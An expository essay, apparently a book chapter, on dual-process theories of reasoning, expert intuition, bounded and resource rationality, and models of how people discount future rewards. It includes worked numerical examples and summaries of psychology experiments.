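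Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used problems like this to find out what people think of first. They asked each participant for the first answer that came to mind, and then for a second answer with no time limit. Psychologists call this the two-response method. Participants also judged whether conclusions followed from premises, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." Here the conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. In half the problems of each kind, the tempting answer was wrong.

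A participant might deliberate before giving her first answer, so Bago and De Neys tried to prevent this in different ways. They ran four experiments, with 419 people in total:

- In the first, they simply told people to answer at once.
- In the second, they set a deadline of three seconds for the first answer. Another group had needed almost that long just to read the question and click on an answer.
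- In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while they gave their first answer. This occupied their working memory.
- In the fourth, people had both the deadline and the dots, and they had to remember the dots until they had given their second answer as well.

The results below are averages over the four experiments, for the problems in which the tempting answer was wrong.

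| First answer | Second answer | Engineers and boxers | Roses and flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

People most often gave a wrong answer and never corrected it, as dual-process theorists would expect. But when they ended up with the right answer, they had usually given it the first time. This was true of 75% of the correct final answers to problems like the one about boxers and 88% of those to problems like the one about roses. The deadline and the dots did not make people less likely to be right from the start. On the boxer problems, 27% of responses were right both times when people were only told to hurry, and 33% when they had both the deadline and the dots.

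Lucky guesses might explain some of these results, since each question had only two possible answers. On the easier boxer problems, in which the tempting answer was right, about 8% of first answers were wrong. If all of these were guesses, there should have been about as many lucky guesses, which would account for roughly a quarter of the correct first answers on the harder version. The same calculation gives about half for the problems about premises and conclusions. The headline figures therefore understate the role of guessing, but guessing cannot explain all the results. On the boxer problems, about 60% of participants also showed the same pattern of first and second answers every time, which people would rarely do if they were guessing.

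A correct first answer might also come from another shortcut. The numbers of engineers and boxers appeared last, with the question, so a participant could simply choose the larger group and ignore the description. Fast thinking probably doesn't handle logic in the same way as deliberate thinking, and Bago and De Neys do not claim that it does, according to a report on the experiments in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society.

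Choosing the larger number does not solve the bat-and-ball problem. In seven studies of this problem, Bago and De Neys (2019, *The Smart System 1*) found that many people who solved it had the right answer before they had time to deliberate. Crossed-out answers on Frederick's test papers show that others corrected themselves, but he did not report how often this happened.

Deliberation still helps. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, cites a study by Lawson and colleagues that covered a wide range of reasoning problems. Participants' accuracy was 62% when they could think freely and 52% when the researchers limited their deliberation. If the right answers had depended entirely on deliberation, accuracy should have fallen much more.

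### Who gets it right the first time?

Stanovich's model, in which deliberate thinking holds back a tempting answer, suggests that more able people reason better because they are better at correcting themselves. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) tested this with the two-response method in *The smart intuitor*. Cognitive ability correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer and at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. Another version of their abstract gives 0.42 and 0.13. They conclude that more able people reason better mainly because they have better intuitions.

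The real difference may be smaller than the gap between these correlations. People rarely correct themselves, so a few problems measure how well each person does it only roughly, which lowers the correlation. The result also doesn't show where the good intuitions come from. Able people may have spent more time thinking through fractions and probability at school, years before the experiment, until the right answers came to them without effort.

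Even people who answer incorrectly often seem to sense that something is wrong. De Neys describes experiments that compare problems with a tempting wrong answer to similar problems whose tempting answer is right. People who give the tempting answer to both kinds tend to take longer and feel less confident on the first kind, even when a deadline or a memory task limits their deliberation, though not every study has found this. In one experiment, Simon Handley and colleagues asked participants only whether a conclusion was believable. Participants took longer and made more mistakes when believability and logic disagreed, although they had no reason to think about logic.

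These results count against Constantin's picture of an inattentive mind. People with almost no chance to concentrate still respond to numbers and logic, and some get the right answer.

### What makes people start deliberating?

De Neys thinks the usual dual-process account also has a conceptual problem. It has to explain how people know when to deliberate. One common explanation is that deliberate thinking monitors fast thinking and takes over when their answers conflict. But the answers cannot conflict until deliberate thinking has produced one. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone whose first answer is "10 cents" would need to have already worked out "5 cents" before she could detect a conflict and start deliberating.

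Adding a third process to compare the two answers doesn't solve the problem, because this process would also have to wait for the second answer. If people instead deliberated all the time, they would waste working memory on questions they can answer at once, like "What is half of $100?" Evans and Stanovich say that people deliberate less when their first answer feels right. This explains why confident people don't check, but not why the same answer feels right to one person and doubtful to another.

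De Neys's solution is that fast thinking can produce both answers. In his revised theory, intuitions vary in strength. When one is much stronger than the others, a person gives that answer without deliberating. When two are about equally strong, she feels uncertain, and if she is uncertain enough, she starts to deliberate. She stops when one answer becomes clearly stronger.

Suppose we could measure the strength of an intuition on a scale from 0 to 10. For one person, "10 cents" might have a strength of 9 and "5 cents" a strength of 1, so she gives the wrong answer without hesitating. For a second person the strengths are 6 and 5, so she stops to think. For a third they are 1 and 9, so she gives the right answer immediately. The theory explains why some people correct themselves and others are right from the start. It also fits a result from the 2017 experiments, in which people who later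 changed their answer had initially been less confident in it.

But no one can measure these strengths directly. If psychologists infer that an intuition was strong because someone acted on it, they can explain any answer afterwards. The theory needs measures that don't depend on the answer, such as confidence or brain activity. In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain while people solved problems like the one about the boxers, and they report evidence that the brain responds to the conflict early.

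Later work points in the same direction. According to Hendrick, in *Rethinking Fast and Slow*, Beucler and De Neys conclude that good reasoners differ from others mainly in having correct intuitions from the start. A defender of the older view can still reply that some participants deliberated before their first answer. De Neys concedes that no experiment can rule this out, because dual-process theorists have never said how many seconds of thought count as deliberation.

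### One process or two?

De Neys's argument leaves open whether fast and deliberate thinking differ in kind. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that they do not, because both consist of following rules. A person might follow the rule "choose the group that the description resembles" or the rule "choose the larger group", which is harder to apply.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also criticized the long lists of features used to distinguish the two types of thinking. Six pairs of features, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, can combine in 64 ways. If there were only two types of thinking, they argued, only two of those combinations should ever occur. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar objection in 2018, arguing that mental processes do not divide neatly into those that are conscious, intentional, controllable and effortful and those that are none of these.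 An experienced driver, for example, changes gear with hardly any effort or awareness, but does it on purpose and can stop.

Evans and Stanovich had already answered much of this. They agree that the features of each type of thinking often don't occur together, but they define the types only by autonomy and the use of working memory. They also agree that both types follow rules, in the sense that a computer could simulate either, but they consider this irrelevant because two different mechanisms can both follow rules.

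Their best evidence comes from experiments on belief bias. In one set of experiments by Evans and colleagues, people accepted the following shares of arguments as valid:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People responded to both logic and belief. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer say this shows only a conflict between two rules. Evans and Stanovich reply that time pressure makes people less logical and more influenced by belief. If hurrying had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more often, and both logic and belief would have influenced them less.

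This is a good argument against the idea that errors under pressure are random, but a weaker one for two types of thinking, because a single process could also fall back on an easier rule when time is short. Evans and Stanovich add that logical and belief-based answers involve different areas of the brain. But so do reading and mental arithmetic, and both can require deliberation. In *Only One?* (2013), Kruglanski replied that Evans and Stanovich's theory, in which deliberate thinking sometimes intervenes, is close to a single-process theory.

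The dispute is hard to settle partly because tasks use working memory to varying degrees. Adding 2 and 2 takes almost none and multiplying 12 by 15 takes a good deal, but adding 12 and 15 is harder to classify. If no sharp boundary separates fast from deliberate thinking, there is no point at which a person who stops concentrating stops being intelligent. Even if the two are distinct, the two-response experiments show that people can reason correctly with either.

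### Is skilled intuition unintelligent?

People tend to respect deliberation more than intuition. In *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2026), 241 people rated six fictional characters, some of whom relied on intuition and others on deliberation, and gave the deliberators higher ratings overall. Yet experts often rely on intuition in the work they do best.

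The psychologist Gary Klein found that fire commanders usually recognised the kind of fire they were facing and acted on the first plan that came to mind, rather than comparing several. That plan was usually good, but before acting they imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They used fast thinking to produce the plan and deliberate thinking to test it.

Klein admired expert intuition, and Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its failures. When they wrote a paper together in 2009, they found that they largely agreed. People can trust an expert's intuition if her environment contains reliable cues and she has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a baby has an infection before blood tests confirm it. Even long practice doesn't give people who pick shares this advantage, because the cues they rely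 on are poor predictors of future prices.

Evans and Stanovich make a similar distinction between benign and hostile environments. In a benign environment, people have practised responding to useful cues, and nobody is trying to exploit them. A hostile environment lacks such cues or has cues that someone else has arranged for his own benefit. Taking the item at eye level saves a person time in her own kitchen, but may lead her to spend too much in a supermarket, where the manager has decided what to put there. The bat-and-ball problem is hostile in this sense because its numbers bring a wrong answer to mind.

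Speed does not make a judgement unintelligent under either Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence or Chollet's. Legg and Hutter consider only how well an agent achieves its goals, so a nurse's quick judgement counts as much as a slow one that leads to the same treatment. Chollet would say that her judgement is a skill, and that her intelligence lies in how efficiently she acquired it. He would say the same of a surgeon who learned a procedure through years of careful study.

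Skilled intuition is narrow, however. The nurse's intuition about sick babies would not help in choosing shares. When people face a problem unlike any they have practised, they need to imagine possibilities and test them, which Evans and Stanovich attribute to deliberate thinking. It would be hard to call an animal or machine generally intelligent if it had only fast responses and no way to learn new ones.

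People who are not concentrating, by contrast, can start. Evans and Stanovich point out that only a whole person can be rational or irrational, not a part of the mind such as the one that recognises faces. General intelligence also seems to belong to the whole person. Fast thinking also helps people decide when to concentrate. In De Neys's example, someone hears that a new colleague is called Sue and then learns that Sue is a man. The surprise makes them stop and wonder whether they misheard. Constantin noticed something similar when her attention drifted between the samples of GPT-2's writing. She wrote that her brain was constantly judging "what's worth the trouble to focus on".

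## How should a mind with limited computing power reason?

Concentrating on one problem leaves less time for others. A shopper who compared every jar of jam by price, sugar content and likely taste would choose a slightly better jam, but she might miss her bus. Bounded rationality is rationality judged relative to an agent's limited time, memory, information and computing power. By that standard, a way of thinking can be good even if it sometimes gives wrong answers, because one that never did would take too many resources or be impossible to carry out.

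### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon gave this idea its modern form in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows almost everything relevant to his choices, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option will satisfy them best. Simon wanted a theory for creatures with the information and computing power that people and other animals actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced that term in 1957.

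Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. An option is good enough if it meets the person's aspiration level, which Simon defined as the "boundary between what is considered satisfactory and unsatisfactory" (quoted in an introduction to his paper from Competition Policy International). In his example, someone selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. A rational seller would choose $25,000 over $16,000 if both offers were available at once. But offers usually arrive one at a time, and a seller who turns down $16,000 may wait months for a better one.

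Satisficing can even be the best possible strategy if the seller sets her level well. Suppose that offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that waiting for each one costs her $200. If she turns down an offer of r dollars, the chance that the next one beats it is (20,000 − r)/10,000, and an offer that beats it does so by (20,000 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives her expected gain from waiting:

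(20,000 − r)² / 20,000

The gain equals the $200 cost when r is $18,000, so she should take the first offer of at least that much. If waiting cost $800 per offer, she should take the first offer of at least $16,000. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) cites a more general result by Caplin and colleagues, who showed that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

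### Why exact reasoning is out of reach

No physical mind could reason about probability as well as economic man, however hard it tried. Bayes' theorem took one line in the mammography problem because there were only two hypotheses, cancer and no cancer. An exact reasoner has to consider every hypothesis that could explain the evidence, and the number of hypotheses can grow explosively. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that there are over 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups, and over 3 million possible patterns of cause and effect among six variables.

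A doctor trying to work out which of 100 diseases a patient has faces 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, because each disease is either present or absent. A computer that checked a billion combinations every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A computer twice as fast could handle only one more disease in the same time.

Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, calls a problem intractable if the computation it requires grows exponentially, or faster, with the size of the problem. Some probability problems are tractable. If diseases occur independently and each has its own symptoms, for example, a doctor can consider them one at a time. But exact inference in general is NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A reasoner who has to act in time must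 therefore approximate on some problems.

Approximation doesn't always help either. Davis reports a result by Johan Kwisthout and colleagues that, for many common kinds of inference, even getting within a fixed distance of the right answer is intractable in general. A mind that always answers quickly will therefore be badly wrong on some problems, and can do well only on those whose structure it can exploit. No physical system could have general intelligence if that required sound reasoning about every problem.

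Limited computing power doesn't directly excuse the standard errors, because the standard problems are tiny. Someone who blames the errors on it has to show that people answer small problems with the same quick methods they need for large ones, and that the effort of switching to a better method would outweigh the benefit.

### The best action or the best program?

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian distinguished four ideas of rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), and Russell returned to them in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997). Both wanted a standard that a real machine could meet.

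- Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). Choosing takes time, so no agent can do this outside trivial environments.
- Calculative rationality means eventually finding the action that would have been best when the agent started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
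- Metalevel rationality means carrying out the best possible calculation for each decision, taking into account the time it uses. The statistician I. J. Good described this idea in 1971.
- Bounded optimality means running the program that does best overall, out of all the programs that the machine could run.

Metalevel rationality requires working out which calculation to do, but this also takes time and is often harder than the original problem. If a chess player with one minute left spends 50 seconds deciding how to use it, she has only ten seconds to choose a move. Deciding first how long to spend on that decision would not help, because that would take time too.

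Bounded optimality avoids the regress because the player doesn't have to find the best program in the middle of a game. A designer can give a chess computer a simple rule in advance, such as spending a thirtieth of its remaining time on each move. The computer will then spend too long on some easy moves and rush some hard ones, but its program is still bounded-optimal if no other program it could run would win more games.

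In Russell and Subramanian's example of an automated mail-sorting facility, reading an address perfectly is no use if the letter has already passed the right bin. An essay published by Edge makes the same point with a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull him out of the way does little good if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

Simon's approach was more limited than bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian observe that one could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed. An agent might therefore choose the best level for a problem where it should not be satisficing at all. Bounded optimality compares whole programs, though finding the best one is hard. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, for which researchers can solve the problem.

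Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is always possible, because it requires only what the machine can do. It also makes a single mistake poor evidence against a reasoner. A machine could always run some program that gets the bat-and-ball problem right, even if the program just stores the answer "5 cents". The mistake counts against the machine only if such a program would also do better across everything the machine has to deal with.

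### The price of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. They define the best mind for a given brain as:

m* = argmax 𝔼[u(l_T)], over every mind m in M_B

- B is the brain, and M_B is the set of minds that it could run.
- m is one of these minds, a rule for choosing the next action from everything experienced so far.
- l_t is the history of the world's states, from S₀ to S_t, that the person has experienced by time t. Her mind responds to it with the action A_t = m(l_t).
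- T is the length of her life, which she doesn't know in advance, so l_T is her complete life history.
- u is utility, or how good that life history is for her.
- 𝔼 is the expected value. It averages over the lifetimes and life histories that could occur in her environment, E, if m chose her actions, and weights each by its probability.
- argmax selects the mind with the highest expected value, and m* is that mind.

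Unlike Legg and Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, m* only has to be the best mind that a particular brain could run in its environment.

Comparing whole lives is impractical, so Lieder and Griffiths divide life into episodes and ask which mental strategy is best for a single judgement or decision. Resource rationality means using that strategy:

h* = argmax { 𝔼[u(result)] − 𝔼[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }, over every heuristic h in H_B

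- H_B is the set of heuristics, or mental strategies, that the brain can carry out, and h is one of them.
- u(result) is the value of the judgement or decision that h produces.
- t_h is the time that h takes.
- ρ (rho) is the amount of mental resources, such as working memory, that it uses or blocks.
- λ (lambda) is what a unit of those resources would be worth, per unit of time, if the person used it for something else.
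- cost(t_h, ρ, λ) is the total value of what she gives up by using this strategy.
- 𝔼 averages over what could happen, given her brain B, her environment E and her starting point s₀. The starting point consists of what she observes, o, and what she already believes, b₀.
- h* is the strategy with the best balance of benefit and cost.

Suppose a woman is choosing a phone contract and her time is worth £12 an hour. Picking the cheapest takes 5 minutes and saves her £90 on average. Comparing every contract in detail takes 65 minutes and saves her £100.

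Value of picking the cheapest = 90 − 1 = £89

Value of comparing in detail = 100 − 13 = £87

She should pick the cheapest, although it is usually the worse contract. If she were buying the same contract for ten employees, the savings would be ten times as large and the thinking would cost the same. Comparing in detail would then be worth £987, and picking the cheapest would be worth £899.

Lieder and Griffiths relax the standard further because people don't fully know their environment. A strategy only has to be the best one given the information a person has gained from experience, other people and evolution. This brings them close to Pei Wang's view of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. It also means that a resource-rational strategy can fail badly when circumstances change.

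### How many samples are enough?

The best amount of thinking can be surprisingly small. Imagine a woman playing a fast card game in which she has to choose between two cards each turn. She can't calculate the odds, but she can imagine how the hand might go. Each imagined hand, or sample, takes one second and favours the better card with probability 0.7. She imagines a few hands and plays the card that does better in most of them. With three samples, she chooses correctly if all three favour the better card or if exactly two do:

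0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

More samples make her more accurate but leave time for fewer turns. The last two columns show how many correct choices she makes in an hour, depending on how long it takes to play a card once she has chosen it.

| Samples per choice | Accuracy | Playing takes 10 seconds | Playing takes 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50% | 180.0 | 36.0 |
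| 1 | 70% | 229.1 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 78% | 217.1 | 53.3 |
| 5 | 84% | 200.9 | 54.8 |
| 7 | 87% | 185.1 | 55.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 170.8 | 55.0 |

When playing a card takes 10 seconds, she does best with a single sample, although she then gets 30% of her choices wrong. Seven samples would improve each choice but cut her turns from 327 an hour to 212. When playing takes 50 seconds, the extra thinking time reduces her turns by a smaller proportion, and seven samples are best. If a wrong card lost her as much as a right one won, she should take five samples even in the faster game.

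Vul and colleagues analyse a harder version, in which the agent doesn't know how strongly the samples favour one option and even the better option is sometimes wrong. If mistakes carry no penalty, the agent should guess without sampling unless acting takes at least twice as long as drawing a sample. If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the agent should draw one sample whenever acting takes less than 10 times as long as sampling.

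People's guesses look as if they come from a few samples. In a study that Vul and colleagues describe, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to that of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real distribution of baking times. Individual answers varied about as much as the baking times, as if each person had thought of one or a few cakes. Vul and colleagues also cite evidence that when one person guesses the same quantity twice, the errors are partly independent. Differences in how much people know about cakes could explain why their answers varied, but not why one person's errors are partly independent.

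Sampling could also explain an error called probability matching. Suppose a light turns green 70% of the time and red 30%, at random. Someone who always predicts green will be right 70% of the time. People often predict green on only about 70% of trials instead, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A person who imagined one outcome on each trial and predicted it would behave this way. The effort of sampling can explain why she matches at first. But it hardly justifies continuing once she has noticed that green is more common, because predicting green every time takes less thought than imagining an outcome and is more accurate.

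### Do people think the right amount?

Lieder and his colleagues have applied the same reasoning to anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to a number the person already had in mind. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

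Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, describes a model in which people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate in small steps. With enough steps, the anchor has no influence on the answer. But each step takes time, so people should stop when another step would improve the estimate too little to justify the time.

In a simplified example, a woman guesses the number of sweets in a jar just after hearing the number 200, although everything she knows points to 100. She starts at 200 and adjusts towards 100. Each adjustment closes a tenth of the remaining gap and takes time worth 2p to her, and she loses 1p for every sweet her answer is off by. The first adjustment saves her 10p, so it is well worth making. The seventeenth would save less than 2p, so she stops after sixteen and answers about 119. If she had started from zero, she would have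 stopped at about 81.

If the penalty for time doubled, she would stop after nine steps, at about 139. If the penalty for errors doubled instead, she would stop after 22 steps, at about 110. Lieder and colleagues tested both effects in two experiments published in 2018. As the model predicted, people showed more anchoring bias when the penalty for time was higher and less when the penalty for errors was higher. This held whether the experimenters supplied the anchor or people came up with their own.

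The experiments support the claim that people have sensible reasons for stopping their adjustment when they do, but they don't explain why anyone should start from an irrelevant number. A person who knows something about Africa would do better to start from her own rough guess, which takes hardly any effort, than from the number given by a spin of a wheel.

Lieder gives a similar account of why people overestimate how often extreme events happen. He calculates that someone who can imagine only a few outcomes of a choice should imagine each outcome o with probability q(o), where:

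q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

Here p(o) is the real probability of the outcome, u(o) is its utility, ū is the average utility of past events, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the average is zero, a safe walk across a frozen lake is worth 1, and falling through the ice is worth −99. If the chance of falling through is 1%, both outcomes get the same weight, since 0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99. Half the crossings the walker imagines should therefore end in a fall, and the walker should then correct for imagining falls more often than they happen. If the walker imagines only a few crossings, this correction will leave some bias.

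As this model predicts, people in Lieder's study overestimated the frequency of events more when they considered the events more extreme. But newspapers also report extreme events more than ordinary ones, which could produce the same pattern.

A better test used bets whose payoffs were hidden until people clicked on them. In one version, people chose among seven bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Looking at a payoff cost the equivalent of 1 cent, the highest possible payoff was 25 cents, and one colour was much more likely than the others. A computer search for the most resource-rational strategy found one that researchers had not described before, in which a person looks only at the payoffs for the most likely colour and takes the first bet that pays about 16 cents or more. The researchers then found that people used this strategy very often in the situations where it was best.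 They had derived the strategy from the task and its costs, so they could not have chosen it to fit people's behaviour.

People still fell short of the best strategy. Lieder estimates that their decisions about such bets were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. In research on planning that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and matched the best strategy on about 55% of their steps. Such percentages can overstate how well people reason, because a poor strategy often does nearly as well as the best one. In the slower card game, for example, a player who took one sample instead of seven would still make about 90% as many correct choices.

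Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from chess. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2022), Evan Russek and colleagues found that players thought longer in positions where extra thought did more to improve their choice of move. This tendency was greater in stronger players. Players therefore seem to divide their time among positions roughly as they should, though this doesn't show that they spend the right amount overall.

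In some tasks, people do not make the best use of their limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people watch a cloud of moving dots, judge whether more are going left or right, and earn points for correct answers. People gather too much evidence and would earn more points if they answered sooner. In 2018 Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many similar findings about perception, where people do worse than their senses would allow. They argued that psychologists should build models that predict what people do, and stop asking whether it is optimal. Limited resources therefore do not fully explain human error, even in simple tasks where researchers can measure fairly well what resources people use.

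### Can thinking costs explain any mistake?

The theory risks explaining too much. Suppose a psychologist observes that the card player takes one sample in the slower game, where seven would be best. He could conclude that she thinks too little, or he could assume that a sample takes her four seconds instead of one, which would make one sample the best choice. If nobody has measured the time per sample, he can make almost any behaviour look optimal by adjusting it.

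In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) recommend a procedure for researchers. The researcher defines a problem and its ideal solution, makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and the resources each one uses, works out the best strategy under those assumptions, and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions. An earlier version of the procedure also ended with an instruction to try again, and Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that its critics would worry that it had no rule for when to stop.

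Lieder and Griffiths later added a rule that researchers can stop revising a model once they have made reasonable attempts to model people's limits accurately, even if people still do substantially worse than the model. They also describe resource rationality as a method for developing theories, not as a new standard for judging people. This defence is sensible, but if researchers assume that people use their resources well and revise the assumed limits until the model fits, they can't use that fit as evidence that people are rational.

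The evidence is better when researchers fix beforehand the resources that reasoning uses, or predict how behaviour will change with them. The study of hidden payoffs fixed them beforehand, and the anchoring experiments predicted how behaviour would change. Nobody has done as much for the Linda problem. Saving effort could explain the error only if comparing the two statements logically takes more effort than judging by resemblance, and no one has measured whether it does.

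Davis objects that most of this research assumes a particular way of representing the problem, then looks for the best way to calculate with it. The mammography problem, for example, requires much less arithmetic with counts than with percentages, so a mind that made the best use of its resources would also choose how to represent a problem. Davis adds that the best strategy for a limited mind may not approximate Bayesian reasoning at all, because simpler heuristics sometimes do better with the same resources.

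### Who finds the best strategy?

Bounded optimality avoids the regress for a machine because its designer chooses the program in advance. Nobody designs people this way, but Lieder and Griffiths argue that people already have good strategies for most decisions from evolution, childhood development and learning, so they rarely have to search for one on the spot.

People still have to choose among the strategies they know. Lieder proposes that they learn from experience to predict how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. They then choose the strategy h with the highest value of:

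𝔼[R | problem, h] − γ × 𝔼[T | problem, h]

R is the reward from the resulting decision, T is the time the strategy takes, and γ (gamma) is the value of a unit of time. The predictions rely on a few features of the problem, such as the length of a list someone has to sort, so making them takes little effort. In three experiments, people who at first thought too little or too much learned to correct this, and people also learned to match their strategy to the problem.

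This makes the regress harmless in practice, but learning and evolution have computational limits too. Iris van Rooij and colleagues have argued that finding a set of heuristics well adapted to an environment can itself be an intractable problem, for evolution as much as for a person. If so, people are not guaranteed to end up with the best strategies their brains could run. Evolution may satisfice, in Simon's sense, and leave them with strategies that are only reasonably good.

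The difficulty of choosing among strategies also helps explain why a mind might have only a few. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual-Process Theories* (2021), Smitha Milli, Lieder and Griffiths calculated how many decision-making systems an agent should have. Having more systems lets an agent match its thinking to each situation more closely, but makes it harder to choose which one to use. The best number depended on how much situations varied and how much computation it took to choose among the systems. When two systems were best, one was fast but made more mistakes, and the other was slow but accurate.

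Having both fast and deliberate thinking could therefore be a sensible way to divide limited resources. The calculation counts against the idea that fast thinking is a defect, because a mind that could only deliberate would be worse off in many environments. It doesn't show that people have two systems, since the best number of systems was different under other conditions.

### What limits do to intelligence

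In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths argues that much of the character of human intelligence comes from its limits. People live for a limited time, so they have to learn from few examples. Each person has only one brain's worth of computing power, so people break large problems into smaller ones and choose what to think about. They can't copy what they know directly into another brain, so they pass it on through language and teaching.

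We would expect a general intelligence to have these abilities, and a mind with unlimited time and memory might never need them. The limits are still not an advantage, because a person who kept her ability to learn quickly and gained a better memory would solve more problems. Griffiths explains why human intelligence takes the form it does, and some errors may come with that form.

The philosopher David Thorstad defends a similar view of rationality in *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024). He follows Simon in shifting attention from what people believe to how they inquire, which includes what they think about, by what method and for how long. In his view, people inquire rationally when they respond to their reasons for expecting a way of inquiring to have the best consequences. A person can therefore inquire rationally and still form a belief that breaks a rule of logic or probability. For example,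 someone may be right to spend only ten seconds on the Linda problem, even if her answer breaks the conjunction rule.

Checking the answer to the bat-and-ball problem takes only a few seconds, but a person who sees nothing special about the problem would have to check every similar answer to catch this one. Suppose she answers 100 small questions a day with the first thing that comes to mind, and 98 of those answers are right. Checking them all at five seconds each would take about eight minutes a day and catch two mistakes. That is worthwhile for a pharmacist measuring doses but not for someone guessing the price of a ball. For most people, it depends on how often their confident first answers are wrong in ordinary life and how serious the mistakes are.

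## Are impulsive choices caused by limited computation?

Anyone who says the ball costs 10 cents is wrong, whatever their preferences, but impulsive choices are harder to judge. Most of Frederick's lowest scorers said they would take $3,400 this month over $3,800 next month. Some may not have seen how good the later offer was, while others may have needed the money or wanted it sooner. A limited computational budget, meaning the time, memory and processing a person can spend on a problem, could explain only the first group's choices.

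### How people discount the future

To discount a reward is to value it less because it comes later. In the standard economic model, exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value in every period:

V = A × δᵗ

Here A is the amount, t is the delay in months, δ (delta) is the share of the value that remains after each month, and V is what the reward is worth today. If δ is 0.96, the reward loses 4% of its remaining value every month.

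In experiments, people usually discount steeply over short delays and much less steeply over long ones. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting and often describe it with a different formula, in which a larger k means steeper discounting:

V = A / (1 + kt)

Present bias is extra weight on rewards available now. Economists model it by adding a number β (beta) to the exponential formula. A reward available now is worth its full amount, A, and any later reward is worth:

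V = β × δᵗ × A

If β is 1, there is no present bias. If it is 0.8, every reward that isn't immediate loses an extra fifth of its value, however long the delay.

Suppose a woman can have $100 on one date or $120 a month later. The table shows what each payment is worth to her today under each model.

| | $100 today | $120 in 1 month | $100 in 12 months | $120 in 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.8) | $100 | $96 | $6.90 | $6.60 |
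| Hyperbolic (k = 0.25) | $100 | $96 | $25 | $28.20 |
| Present bias (β = 0.8, δ = 0.99) | $100 | $95 | $70.90 | $84.20 |

In all three models she takes $100 today over $120 in a month. When both payments are at least a year away, she still chooses the $100 in the exponential model but prefers to wait for the $120 in the other two. Those two models therefore produce a preference reversal, in which she plans a year ahead to wait but takes the smaller sum once it is available.

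Economists use exponential discounting as a normative standard because an exponential discounter never abandons a plan merely because time has passed. She can meet this standard however impatient she is. The exponential discounter in the table is consistent but extremely impatient, since a reward loses a fifth of its value to her with each month of delay. Impatience is therefore not a reasoning error in itself, and a reversal is a better candidate for one.

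### Wanting rewards sooner or finding them hard to value

Hyperbolic discounting has two main explanations. One is that it reflects what people want. They care a great deal about having things now, and hardly care whether they wait six years or seven. The other is that people find delayed rewards hard to value. To decide what $50 in a year is worth today, a person has to combine the amount, the delay and her own patience. If she can't do this precisely, she may make a rough guess that gives too little weight to the delay.

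Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, describe such guesses with a simple formula:

average stated value = λ × true value + (1 − λ) × default

The true value is what the payment is worth to her, given her patience. The default is the answer she would give before thinking about the problem. Lambda (λ) is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when her thinking is less precise.

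Suppose that $100 really does lose 4% of its value to her each month, that her default is $50, and that λ is 0.7.

| Delay | True value | Stated value | Monthly loss implied by stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $96.00 | $82.20 | 17.8% |
| 1 year | $61.27 | $57.89 | 4.5% |
| 7 years | $3.24 | $17.27 | 2.1% |

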